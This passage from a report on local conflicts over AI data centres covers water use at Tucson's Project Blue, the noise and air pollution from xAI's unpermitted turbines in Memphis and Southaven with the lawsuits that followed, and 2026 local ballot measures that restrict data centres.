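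Amazon Web Services withdrew after the change. By December 2025 Beale was reportedly in talks with Meta, although it would not confirm this. The county sale had to close by 25 December. Supervisor Matt Heinz, who supported the project, wanted Beale to make its promises on air cooling and renewable energy binding before then, and said only fraud or other criminal conduct would justify stopping the sale. Opponents argued that the county should refuse to sell anyway and fight the developer in court. The sale went through, and a renewed agreement with the county committed Beale to air cooling.

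### Groundwater wells and the construction meter

The finished site will still need water for kitchens, bathrooms, fire suppression and filling the cooling loop. In January 2026 the state water department approved two wells there, with a combined limit of 96.5 acre-feet a year. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Beale expects to use only 17 to 22 acre-feet, plus one to three million gallons (about 3 to 9 acre-feet) to fill the loop. Equipment manufacturers recommend changing the water in the loop every five to ten years. Kunichoff reports that a contractor has drilled the wells.

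Arizona law makes it hard for a city to prevent this kind of pumping. Researchers at the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University warned in a draft report that a company a city refuses may come to the area anyway and pump groundwater. An industrial user close to a water provider's service area has to ask the provider first. If the provider says no, the state must still issue a pumping permit to a user that meets the other legal requirements. The rules protect neighbouring wells from a rapid fall in water level, but they do not require industrial users to replace the water they take from the aquifer.

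Construction led to another dispute, over water for controlling dust. The contractor, Ames Construction, had used a portable meter to draw two acre-feet of water from a city hydrant and trucked it to the site. City officials found out when a resident asked Lee's office where the water was coming from. They revoked the meter on 24 April 2026, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*, and the city manager demanded that Beale replace the water.

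Beale said that its contractor had followed the standard procedure. A city spokesman agreed that Ames had applied for the meter correctly, but told the Arizona Daily Star that it had no permission to take drinking water outside the city's service area. In May the county cited Ames for failing to control dust on two days, which Ames blamed on the loss of the meter. In July a local recycling business also stopped selling water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). Neither the loss of the meter nor the end of these sales stopped construction for long, and by October crews had cleared much of the desert brush.

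Later in August 2025, Tucson's council passed an ordinance requiring large water users to apply for its approval, and in September 2026 it was due to consider changes that some environmental advocates thought too weak (Casanova, 2026, *Tucson is set to approve changes for large water users*). The Morrison Institute at Arizona State University found that at least ten municipal water providers in Arizona limit new large users. These rules apply to buying city water and do not restrict groundwater pumping outside the city.

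### Do data centres use enough water to matter?

People who think the concern is exaggerated usually point to yearly totals. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that better oversight and new cooling systems can make the demand manageable. Han and colleagues project that, even without efficiency improvements, data centres will account for only 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of withdrawals from American public water systems in 2030.

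Data centres in the Phoenix area used an estimated 385 million gallons of water in a year, or about 1,180 acre-feet, according to Grist. Ten times that amount would still be less than half a per cent of the region's total use in 2024. Farming accounts for around 35 per cent. Sarah Porter of the Kyl Center told Phoenix New Times that people quote industrial water use in gallons "to scare people", while experts use acre-feet.

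Critics reply that a national average doesn't measure the strain on a local water supply. Data centres that use evaporative cooling need the most water on the hottest days, when homes and gardens also need more. Han and colleagues found that a data centre's highest daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. At six times the average, the first phase of Project Blue would have needed about 2.4 million gallons on its peak day. A utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants large enough for that day, even if the yearly total is modest.

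Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they do not become more efficient. New York City's average daily supply is about 1,000 million gallons. One data centre proposal in Newton County, Georgia, included a request for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's spare supply. Technology companies can pay for new waterworks, but these may take years to build. One project in Indiana will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion.

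Data centres' share of water use can also be much higher in some regions than nationally. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin estimate that data centres could use 3 to 9 per cent of Texas's water by 2040 (*Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain*). In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (2026), Jamie Jeffrey, the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, writes that one large data centre can use as much water as the whole town. Lochbuie has adopted a five-year moratorium on data centres.

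Comparisons between data centres and ordinary buildings depend on which data centres are sampled. Industry groups cite JLARC's Virginia study to argue that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku found that the typical site in their sample withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, 6.7 times as much as a large office, based on office figures from 2012. Their sample came mainly from big technology companies' own reports and covered sites around the world, so it is probably a better guide to a new hyperscale campus than to an average data centre.

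Both sides' main figures can be correct, because a small yearly total can include a very high peak. A host community needs to know how much spare water and capacity it has in a dry summer, and what else it might want to use them for. Porter, who sees no immediate crisis in Arizona, still worries that a city could commit water to a data centre and later be unable to supply a different business.

Tucson's future water supply is unusually uncertain. In July 2026 the state renewed its finding that the city has enough water for 100 years (Davis, 2026, *Tucson has 100-year water supply, state finds*). Two days later, *Is Tucson's 47 years' worth of groundwater enough if CAP is slashed?* (Davis, 2026) reported that the city could lose between 6 and nearly 85 per cent of its Colorado River water, depending on how much the authorities cut deliveries through the canal that brings it. Project Blue would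 have been a minor cause of any shortage, but residents had good reason to be cautious about a large new customer.

### What the refusal gained and lost

The council's decision saved a lot of water. Beale now expects the first phase to use about 22 acre-feet, 95 per cent less than the 440 in the original plan. The city estimates that one acre-foot supplies four houses, so 22 would supply about 88. Even if the first phase pumped the maximum its permits allow, it would use 78 per cent less than originally planned.

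However, the remaining water will come from the aquifer. The original plan relied mainly on treated wastewater, which Beale would have had to replace. Tucson also lost the expected tax revenue and the pipeline, which could have saved up to 306 acre-feet of drinking water a year at Los Reales alone, many times what the data centre's wells are expected to supply.

Lee was right that the project would go ahead without the city, and that the city would lose its power to set conditions. Her worry that water would be less protected proved only partly right, because without city water Beale chose a design that needs far less of it. The county, which had more influence while it still owned the land, made that design a condition. But the city's refusal did not reduce the site's demand for electricity, and it could not give residents the control over AI that Lee said many of them wanted.

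## Noise and exhaust: xAI's sites in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, trains and runs its chatbot, Grok, at two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, known as Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The grid could not supply enough electricity on the company's timetable, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them without air permits, first in Memphis and then across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By December 2026 xAI was removing the temporary turbines, but Mississippi had approved a permanent gas plant on the same site. No court had yet decided whether the company had broken the law.

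### Where the noise comes from

In most data centres, the constant noise comes from the cooling system's fans and the humming compressors in its chillers (refrigeration machines). The fans work hardest in hot weather, when neighbours are most likely to have their windows open. The backup diesel generators are louder but seldom run.

A gas turbine that supplies a site's everyday power runs day and night. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot, expanding gases to spin a generator. Sound escapes through the air intake, the exhaust stack and the casing. Jet engines work in much the same way. Jason Haley, who lives half a mile from the turbines, told Southaven's aldermen that they sounded "like a jet engine on a runway", according to Desoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen*.

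### Why a hum can pass a legal limit

Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB), on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 dB means ten times as much sound energy, though most people hear it as about twice as loud. Ears are less sensitive to low-pitched sound than to mid-pitched sound, so meters usually apply A-weighting (dBA), which reduces the contribution of low-pitched sound to the reading. C-weighting (dBC) reduces it much less.

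The choice of weighting matters for a deep hum. A steady 63-hertz tone with an unweighted level of 70 dB reads about 69 dBC but only 44 dBA, because A-weighting takes off 26 dB at that pitch. It would easily pass a night-time limit of 50 dBA. Walls and closed windows also block high-pitched sound better than low, so the hum makes up more of what a person hears in bed. The World Health Organization's 1999 guidelines recommended no more than 30 dBA of continuous noise in bedrooms, and less if much of it was low-frequency.

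Noise from data centres and their power sources can cause headaches, stress and disrupted sleep, which affect thinking and the heart, according to the AI Now Institute. The evidence of harm in Southaven comes mainly from residents' accounts. According to the *Complaint* (2026) by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, one of its members, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs at night.

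### How distance and numbers change the level

The sound level from one machine falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Ten identical machines produce ten times the sound energy, which adds 10 dB at every distance. Mississippi's regulator counted 69 turbines at Southaven in July 2026, and 69 identical machines would add about 18 dB to the level of one.

| Distance | One machine | Ten machines | 69 machines |
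|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 70 dB | 80 dB | 88 dB |
| 200 metres | 64 dB | 74 dB | 82 dB |
| 400 metres | 58 dB | 68 dB | 76 dB |
| 800 metres | 52 dB | 62 dB | 70 dB |

At 800 metres, or about half a mile, 69 machines would be as loud as one machine at 100 metres.

These figures are not estimates for Southaven, where the turbines differ in size, stand some way apart and may not all run at once. The example also leaves out pitch and everything between the machines and the listener. Air absorbs high-pitched sound more than low-pitched sound, so distant machinery sounds deeper. Hills and buildings can block sound, while wind or a layer of warm air above cool air at night can bend it down towards houses.

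xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Haley, whose house stands on higher ground, said it had failed to muffle the whirring. Such walls work best against high-pitched noise, and only for people low enough to be in their acoustic shadow.

The acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported in March 2026 that the plant's low-frequency noise could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. If the firm used the usual rule that each 10 dB increase doubles the loudness, the noise could be 20 to 40 dB above the background.

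### Turbines in two states

The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's chamber of commerce, announced xAI's arrival in June 2024. Musk has said that building a data centre from scratch could have taken two years, so the company looked for an empty factory and found a former Electrolux plant in South Memphis. xAI was using temporary turbines there before the end of the year.

Early in 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Four months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, flew over the site and found 35 turbines. The centre threatened to sue, and the Shelby County Health Department approved the permit for 15. The NAACP and another group appealed, but in December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to an online timeline, *Primary documents*. By then the temporary turbines had gone from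 Memphis. A lawyer at the centre told Scientific American that they disappeared at around the time similar machines began to appear in Mississippi.

The Mississippi site is a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, about a mile from Colossus 2. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought it in July 2025. On 25 July xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality of its plans, and the department replied four days later in a two-paragraph letter, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The department considered the turbines exempt from air permits because they were "mobile", as each would remain on a trailer, and "temporary", as each would be at the site for less than 12 months.

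The first turbines arrived within days. There were 18 by the end of August and 27 by December. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that temporary turbines above federal emission thresholds might still need permits, but xAI kept adding turbines. The state counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July. By then the plant could produce about 1,775 MW, more than a third of what Virginia's data centres were using at the end of 2024.

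### What the turbines emit and what a permit requires

Inside a turbine, heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, or NOx. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways, and researchers have linked long-term exposure to heart and lung disease and early death. In sunlight, NOx helps form ozone, which is the main ingredient of smog and can set off asthma attacks. NOx also helps form PM2.5, fine particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Turbines emit some PM2.5 directly, along with cancer-causing formaldehyde and carbon monoxide. Backup diesel generators also produce NOx and particles.

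Operators can remove most of the NOx by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst, a method called selective catalytic reduction. When there were 33 turbines at Southaven, only the 14 smallest had suitable controls, according to the NAACP's brief.

In areas that meet federal air standards, as Southaven's county officially does, the Clean Air Act treats a plant as a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. The owner of a major source must get a permit before building it, install the best available pollution controls, and show by computer modelling that it will not push air pollution above federal limits. The test uses potential emissions, meaning what the equipment could emit if it ran all year, so a regulator can apply it before anyone has measured the plant's emissions.

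| Southaven turbines | Potential NOx (tons a year) | Potential PM2.5 (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary, December 2025 | 1,733 | 182 |
| 33 temporary, April 2026 | 2,508 | 236 |
| 41 permanent, under the March 2026 permit | about 425 | not given |

All of these figures come from the NAACP's brief, which takes the one for the permanent plant from modelling done for MZX Tech. The next-largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the latest year with data. The alleged emissions rose as the fleet grew. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, published by Tom's Hardware, puts them at more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

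The permanent plant will have a capacity of about 1,200 MW, against at least 495 MW for the first 27 temporary turbines, and could emit only about a tenth as much NOx per megawatt. This supports xAI's argument that the temporary turbines are a stopgap until cleaner power is available, but it also shows how much pollution a permit could have prevented from the start. According to MZX Tech's own modelling, the permanent plant's pollution could still exceed "significant impact levels", which are screening thresholds rather than health limits, as far as 20 kilometres away.

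### Why the air measurements disagree

Two groups of researchers have studied the plant with TEMPO, a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (August 2026) compared the air within 20 kilometres of the plant before and after it opened. The researchers checked their method against stack monitors at other American power plants and corrected for the difference. They estimated that turbines without catalytic controls emitted 0.93 ± 0.18 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, about 28 MW of such turbines running all year would reach the 250-ton threshold.

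*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (November 2026) compared nitrogen dioxide readings near the plant in 2026 with those from the same days and hours in the two previous years. Levels had risen by about half as the turbine fleet expanded, the most unusual increase since 2020 among 656 US urban locations.

xAI said in a statement to SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, that its turbines "use advanced emission control technology" and that monitoring shows the local air meets or exceeds EPA standards. The City of Memphis reported in 2025 that brief tests near Colossus 1 had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it checked, but it did not test for ozone.

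Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, put up three monitors at her home. Over four months, PM2.5 was above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time, according to a preliminary analysis reported by Scientific American. Traffic, other industry and smoke would also have raised the readings, and the monitors could not measure how much of the PM2.5 came from the turbines.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the satellite measures all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the top of the atmosphere, while Logsdon's monitors measured particles at one house. Air can also meet a federal standard after a large new source has made it worse. The permit rules for cleaner areas are partly meant to prevent that, so the company's statement does not address the complaint that it had no permit. The satellite data are strong evidence that the turbines added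 a lot of nitrogen dioxide. It is much harder to say how much extra pollution people breathed, and none of these measurements can show that the plant caused a particular person's illness.

### Neighbourhoods with a history of industry

Colossus 1 is among mostly Black neighbourhoods that had industry around them long before xAI arrived. The area has a rail yard, a steel mill and a gas plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company. KeShaun Pearson, who grew up there with severe allergies and now leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, told Scientific American that companies treat such places as "the path of least resistance". The American Lung Association gave both Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and Southaven's DeSoto County an F for high-ozone days between 2022 and 2024.

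An old industrial site is attractive to a company because it may already have power lines, a gas supply and zoning that allows heavy industry by right. But nearby residents already breathe pollution from existing sources, and each new source adds to it, even if that source would be acceptable on its own.

Krystal Polk also objects to how xAI has behaved. Her parents built a house opposite the Southaven plant, on land her great-great-grandparents had bought when few Black families there owned property. Polk told Scientific American that before TVA built a gas plant nearby, its staff visited several times to explain the project and hear the family's concerns. xAI's representatives never visited, but they have stopped her relatives near the house to ask what they were doing. She and her children now carry tax records to prove they own the house.

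### The case for the project

Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, has emphasised revenue most. Musselwhite expects xAI to bring in $60 million a year for the city, county and schools by 2028, including $20 million for the city, nearly a quarter of its main operating budget. Musselwhite told aldermen that the money would pay for police, parks and infrastructure. According to NBC News, the mayor has argued that turning xAI away would be like rejecting FedEx in the 1970s. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, calls the investment of more than $20 billion the largest in the state's history and expects it to create thousands of jobs. Musselwhite's figure was a little over 100 jobs, so Reeves may be counting construction work or jobs created elsewhere.

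In Memphis, the chamber of commerce promoted Colossus 1 as the largest investment by a newcomer in the city's history. The mayor, Paul Young, says xAI did not ask for a property tax reduction, which for other companies can be as much as 75 per cent. The city will spend a quarter of the tax it collects from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, on projects within five miles of two of the sites, which at least directs money to the people most affected. xAI stopped work on a water-recycling plant that it had offered to build, and the city had no binding agreement requiring the company to finish it.

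The company and the federal government also argue that other people depend on the turbines. A Pentagon official said in a court statement that Grok supports the US military and that American forces had used it in attacks on Iran, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Benzinga (2026) reported that xAI told the court in August that Grok "would largely cease to function" if the turbines suddenly stopped. Other AI companies would lose capacity too, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use both data centres.

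These are serious reasons not to switch the turbines off immediately, but they do not explain why xAI did not apply for permits sooner, or why it fitted controls to only 14 of the turbines. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, called the company's approach "quick and dirty" and said it burned more gas than a modern power plant would to produce the same electricity.

### What residents could do, and when

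Mississippi must let the public comment before it permits a major source of pollution. The state had exempted the temporary turbines, so residents had no chance to comment before those turbines arrived. The hearing on 17 February 2026 concerned only the 41 permanent turbines, and 27 turbines were already on the site. More than 300 people attended, and every speaker was opposed. Local reports said that nobody from the permit board came and nobody from xAI spoke. The board approved the permit unanimously three weeks later, and residents said the existing turbines then got louder, according to the Mississippi Free Press. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reported that environmental groups challenged the permit, but the board upheld it after a two-day hearing in November.

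The Clean Air Act allows citizen suits, in which private people and groups sue a polluter for breaking the Act's rules. They must first warn the company, the state and the EPA, then wait 60 days. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February and sued on 14 April, more than eight months after the first turbines arrived. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and proper pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

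An organisation can bring such a case if at least one of its members could. The NAACP's complaint described members living from less than one mile to about five and a half miles from the plant. The longer distance is far more than the 2,000 feet accepted in the Virginia zoning case. Pollution can affect people who live too far away to lose a view, so people farther from a site can have the right to sue over it.

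xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the state had exempted the turbines and that only the government may enforce federal law. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected both arguments, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The state's opinion did not bind the court, Brown wrote, and the turbines were not mobile sources under the relevant rules. Federal rules count a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, had defended the turbines as "unpermitted" but "not illegal", and that is now much harder to argue.

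The federal government has taken xAI's side. In October, Brown let the Justice Department join the case but would not let it end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

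The NAACP's suit is about air pollution and cannot compensate people for lost sleep. Logsdon, Haley and a third resident filed a class action over the noise on 8 June, claiming private nuisance. A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their property, so the claim does not depend on whether xAI needed a permit or broke a decibel limit. The plaintiffs say more than 10,000 people live in the affected area, and they want compensation, punitive damages and an order to reduce the noise. xAI has asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which it says rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Residents of southern Memphis filed a similar case in September over noise, dust and ash, according to *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*, a page by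 Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them.

A city can enforce its noise ordinance without waiting for a lawsuit, but residents usually depend on officials to act, and Southaven's leaders wanted the project. Residents gave the aldermen a petition with more than 700 signatures. Musselwhite responded with a $12.8 million plan for an earth bank and evergreen trees, and said the loudest stage was temporary. Even strict enforcement might not have helped with the low hum if the limit was in dBA, which gives less weight to low frequencies.

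As in the zoning cases, it made no difference whether residents used AI. Logsdon told Scientific American that she was not against AI, and her son had admired Musk before the turbines came.

### The position in December 2026

On 30 July, just before the first turbines reached their 12-month limit, Mississippi agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. xAI must remove the others in stages, the last by July 2027. Removal has since gone faster than required. xAI has connected to the TVA grid and was due to cut the number of turbines to 21 in the first week of December and 12 by the end of the year, according to The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall*.

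The new grid connection is the more direct reason for the reduction, though residents' campaigns may have added to the pressure. In Memphis, the temporary turbines were removed after a threat to sue, and the council has given initial approval to a pause on new data centres. Expansion continues in Southaven, where Musk announced two more data centres in the autumn (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

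## Votes on data centres: Port Washington and the November 2026 ballots

On 7 April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided that the city must ask them before it offers large tax incentives to developers. The vote came too late to affect the $15 billion data centre campus that had prompted it. It appears to have been the first referendum of its kind in the United States (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*). By 13 November, voters around the country had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year and had favoured limits in 46 of them (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

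### The campus and its tax district

Port Washington has roughly 12,000 people and lies on Lake Michigan, north of Milwaukee. Vantage Data Centers is building a data centre campus there, which Oracle and OpenAI will operate. Vantage has bought more than 1,900 acres and plans to build on 672 of them, according to WUWM's *Port Washington voters approve TID referendum* (2026).

Opponents focused on the city's financial support for the project. A Wisconsin city can create a tax increment district, or TID, in an area it wants to develop. It records the starting value of the property there, called the base value. As new buildings make the property more valuable, the city spends the extra tax on infrastructure or incentives. Once it has covered those costs, it closes the district and the extra tax goes to ordinary public services.

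The council approved a district for the campus, TID No. 5, on 18 November 2025, according to the residents' *Amended complaint* (2026). Vantage pays about $175 million for infrastructure up front, and the city repays it from the extra property tax the campus generates. Great Lakes Neighbors United, a group opposed to the project, put the total repayments at more than $458 million over 18 years, including interest, and argued that the project did not need a subsidy. The city replied that the district used only Vantage's taxes, according to *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (Schulz, 2026). Both claims could be true. Although the repayments come from tax on Vantage's own property, the public is giving up revenue if the company would have built there anyway.

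Residents also disagreed with the city about how much it had told them. Lynde Uihlein, a neighbour, asked for records about the data centre and sued when officials did not supply them all. In November 2026 a judge ruled that the city had broken the state's open records law (Calvi, 2026, *Port Washington data center*). Uihlein won damages for the delay and omissions (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*). The council had approved the tax district about a year before the ruling, and construction was well under way by the time the judge ruled.

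### The petition and the April vote

Residents collected more than 1,000 signatures for their own ordinance, according to Duran's *Port Washington residents approve referendum requiring TID vetting* (2026). They filed the petition on 13 November 2025, five days before the council approved TID No. 5. The city attorney doubted that the ordinance was legal, but Wisconsin's courts do not let a council reject a petition on that ground. The council had to adopt the text unchanged or put it to the voters, and in December it chose a vote, according to the City of Port Washington's *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* (2026). Business groups sued to keep the question off the ballot, but Judge Adam Gerol refused, saying "People have a right to vote", according to Ziehm's *Judge refuses to block Port TIF referendum*.

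The ordinance requires a majority of voters to approve a tax increment district before the city creates it, if the base value is $10 million or more or the project costs are above $10 million. The full text, in the City of Port Washington's *Notice of Referendum* (2026), also covers any district that needs "large capital expenditure". The ordinance does not define that phrase, and the city agreed in court that this was a problem.

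Voters therefore control the tax district but have no direct say over the building. A company that needs no incentive can still build wherever the zoning allows. The rule also covers projects unrelated to computing. According to Ozaukee Press' *Data center-driven TIF referendum tops ballot*, two of the city's four existing districts would have needed a vote: the data centre's and an older one that paid to revive the downtown.

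The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66.4 per cent, according to the City of Port Washington's *Certification of the Board of Canvassers* (2026). It won in eight of the nine wards and tied 2–2 in the other. Just over half of registered voters turned out, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters handily pass referendum giving them a voice*, so about a third of all registered voters voted yes.

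The ordinance applies only to districts created after it took effect, so it does not affect TID No. 5. Great Lakes Neighbors United challenged that district separately, but Judge Gerol dismissed the case in September 2026. In October, Gerol also dismissed the business groups' suit against the ordinance, though a higher court could still hear an appeal. Under Wisconsin law, the mayor cannot veto the ordinance, and for two years only another public vote can repeal or change it.

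The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, which led the business groups' suit, says that state law already requires public notices, hearings and a review board for these districts. It expects the extra uncertainty to drive investment elsewhere (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). Christine Le Jeune of Great Lakes Neighbors United answered, "Residents asked for a say before large amounts of public money are committed." The business groups have a point that the $10 million threshold is low. It is less than 6 per cent of the infrastructure cost that provoked the petition, so the rule could delay a block of flats until the next election. But the existing process had allowed the city to commit to its largest project by far without asking voters.

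### Which decisions can go to a vote

American law generally distinguishes between legislative acts, which make rules, and administrative acts, which apply them. In many places, residents can vote to pass a rule themselves, such as a ban on data centres above a certain size, or to overturn one their council has passed. They normally cannot vote on an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a building permit for a particular data centre.

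States draw this line in different places. In Wisconsin, an ordinance proposed by citizens must be legislative. It cannot repeal an existing ordinance, give a city powers it does not have, or change procedures set by state law. Residents also cannot use a petition to create or change zoning, according to Justia's *2022 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations* (2022). The Port Washington petitioners therefore could not have banned data centres through zoning, which probably helps explain why they targeted tax districts.

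Supporters of Port Washington's ordinance had a useful precedent in a case from the village of Mount Horeb, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2003) upheld residents' right to propose an ordinance requiring a binding vote on any construction project costing $1 million or more. The business groups argued that Port Washington's ordinance was different because it interfered with the state's detailed procedure for tax districts. The city largely shared the business groups' concerns, so the residents' group had to defend the measure in court.

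Ohio gives voters more control over land use. In Wilmington, residents forced a vote on the council's decision to rezone four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data centre. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 per cent of the turnout in the last election for governor, and handed in 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

Many petitions never lead to a vote. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions did not include legal descriptions of the land. Strict procedure worked against opponents here, though it had helped those fighting Virginia's Digital Gateway. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that residents were challenging, which cancelled the vote. The mayor pointed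 out that the council could pass the ordinance again at the next meeting.

Even a successful vote may have no legal force. A binding vote makes or blocks a law, but an advisory vote only tells officials what residents think. All seven of the Illinois measures in November were advisory. Since June 2023, Wisconsin has allowed local governments to hold advisory votes on only a few subjects, such as spending from property tax, according to Wisconsin Watch (2024). A council there may therefore be unable to hold an advisory vote on whether residents want a data centre.

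### The results of 3 November 2026

The largest set of votes took place on the day of the midterm elections. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, found 42 questions specifically about data centres, in 39 jurisdictions and eight states. Thirty-two were binding and ten advisory. The side favouring restrictions won every vote, with 60.1 to 88.3 per cent of the vote and a median of 77.2 per cent.

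Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 measures that day, and 40 of the results favoured limits (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The table sorts both counts into the same categories.

| Type of question | Miklian | Ballotpedia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, pauses or conditions | 26 | 25 | All passed |
| Binding approval of a site or agreement | 6 | 6 | All failed |
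| Advisory, against development | 3 | 2 | All passed |
| Advisory, for development | 7 | 7 | All failed |
| Review rule for large projects in general | 0 | 1 | Failed |
| Total | 42 | 41 | |

The last type of question appeared only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected the proposed rule by 325 to 105. The rule would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project of any kind. Miklian counted only questions about data centres, which would exclude this one. The two lists also differ slightly on which other measures qualify. Some are hard to classify, such as a rule in Grove City, Ohio, that requires a public vote on any development using more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

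Ballotpedia's total of 47 for the year also counts six measures from before November, all of which went in favour of limits. These included Port Washington's and Measure NDC in Monterey Park, California, in June 2026, which amended the city's land-use plan to prohibit data centres. Monterey Park's city government put the measure on the ballot itself, so residents did not need a petition. The vote went further than Port Washington's because it decided whether anyone could build a data centre in the city. Four more measures were due in December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

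The November results did not follow party lines. Miklian could match 38 of the jurisdictions to their 2024 presidential vote, and 29 of them had favoured Donald Trump. The restrictive side won 79.7 per cent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump took 77 per cent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 per cent in Granville, Ohio, which had voted for Kamala Harris. Most of these places leaned Republican, so the results are hard to explain as a protest by Democrats against the president's support for AI companies.

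### How much the votes reveal

The restrictive side won 29 of Miklian's questions with a yes and 13 with a no. Voters understood which answer would limit data centres, so the lopsided result does not come from people voting no when a question is confusing or yes when it sounds reasonable.

A measure's wording still affects what its result means. People who voted for a six-month pause in Maine may be happy to have a data centre once there are rules for it, while those who voted for a permanent ban presumably are not. Harwood's result is even harder to interpret. Newsweek described it as a vote in favour of data centres, but the mayor, Blake Hankey, said the rule would have affected other businesses and cost too much for a small city (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The rule would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was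 already building there. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that residents who supported the rule blamed the campaign against it for much of their defeat.

The places that voted are not a random sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data centres, helped word the measures in many of the state's towns (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). A petition needs organised opponents, so a town that is content with its data centre is unlikely to hold a vote. A Bowling Green State University poll, which did not depend on where anyone had petitioned, found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. The poll question differed from most of those on the ballot,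 but the result suggests that opposition was widespread well beyond the towns that voted.

A local vote is much more inclusive than a lawsuit, because voters do not have to show that they live close to the site and would be harmed by it, as the Digital Gateway's neighbours had to. An eligible voter who has never used chatbots counts the same as one who uses them all day. But the people nearest the site get no extra votes, so if most residents want the tax revenue, they can outvote the few who would hear the fans. The results cannot show whether a majority should be able to refuse a project altogether.

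Municipal votes also exclude people who live outside the boundary, though noise, traffic and the cost of new power lines may affect them. Some of Port Washington's opponents lived in the surrounding area and could not vote in the April referendum. One of them was Uihlein, who won the records case against the city. She lives in the Town of Port Washington, a separate municipality, according to Ozaukee Press' *Data center TIF challenge paused for a rewrite*.

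## State pauses and electricity bills: New York, Maine and Texas

When a utility builds a power line to supply a data centre, households across its whole territory may help pay for it. Concern about bills, water and the reliability of the grid led three state governments to act in 2026. Maine's legislature passed a pause on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it in April. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause in July. In August the governor of Texas stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited them.

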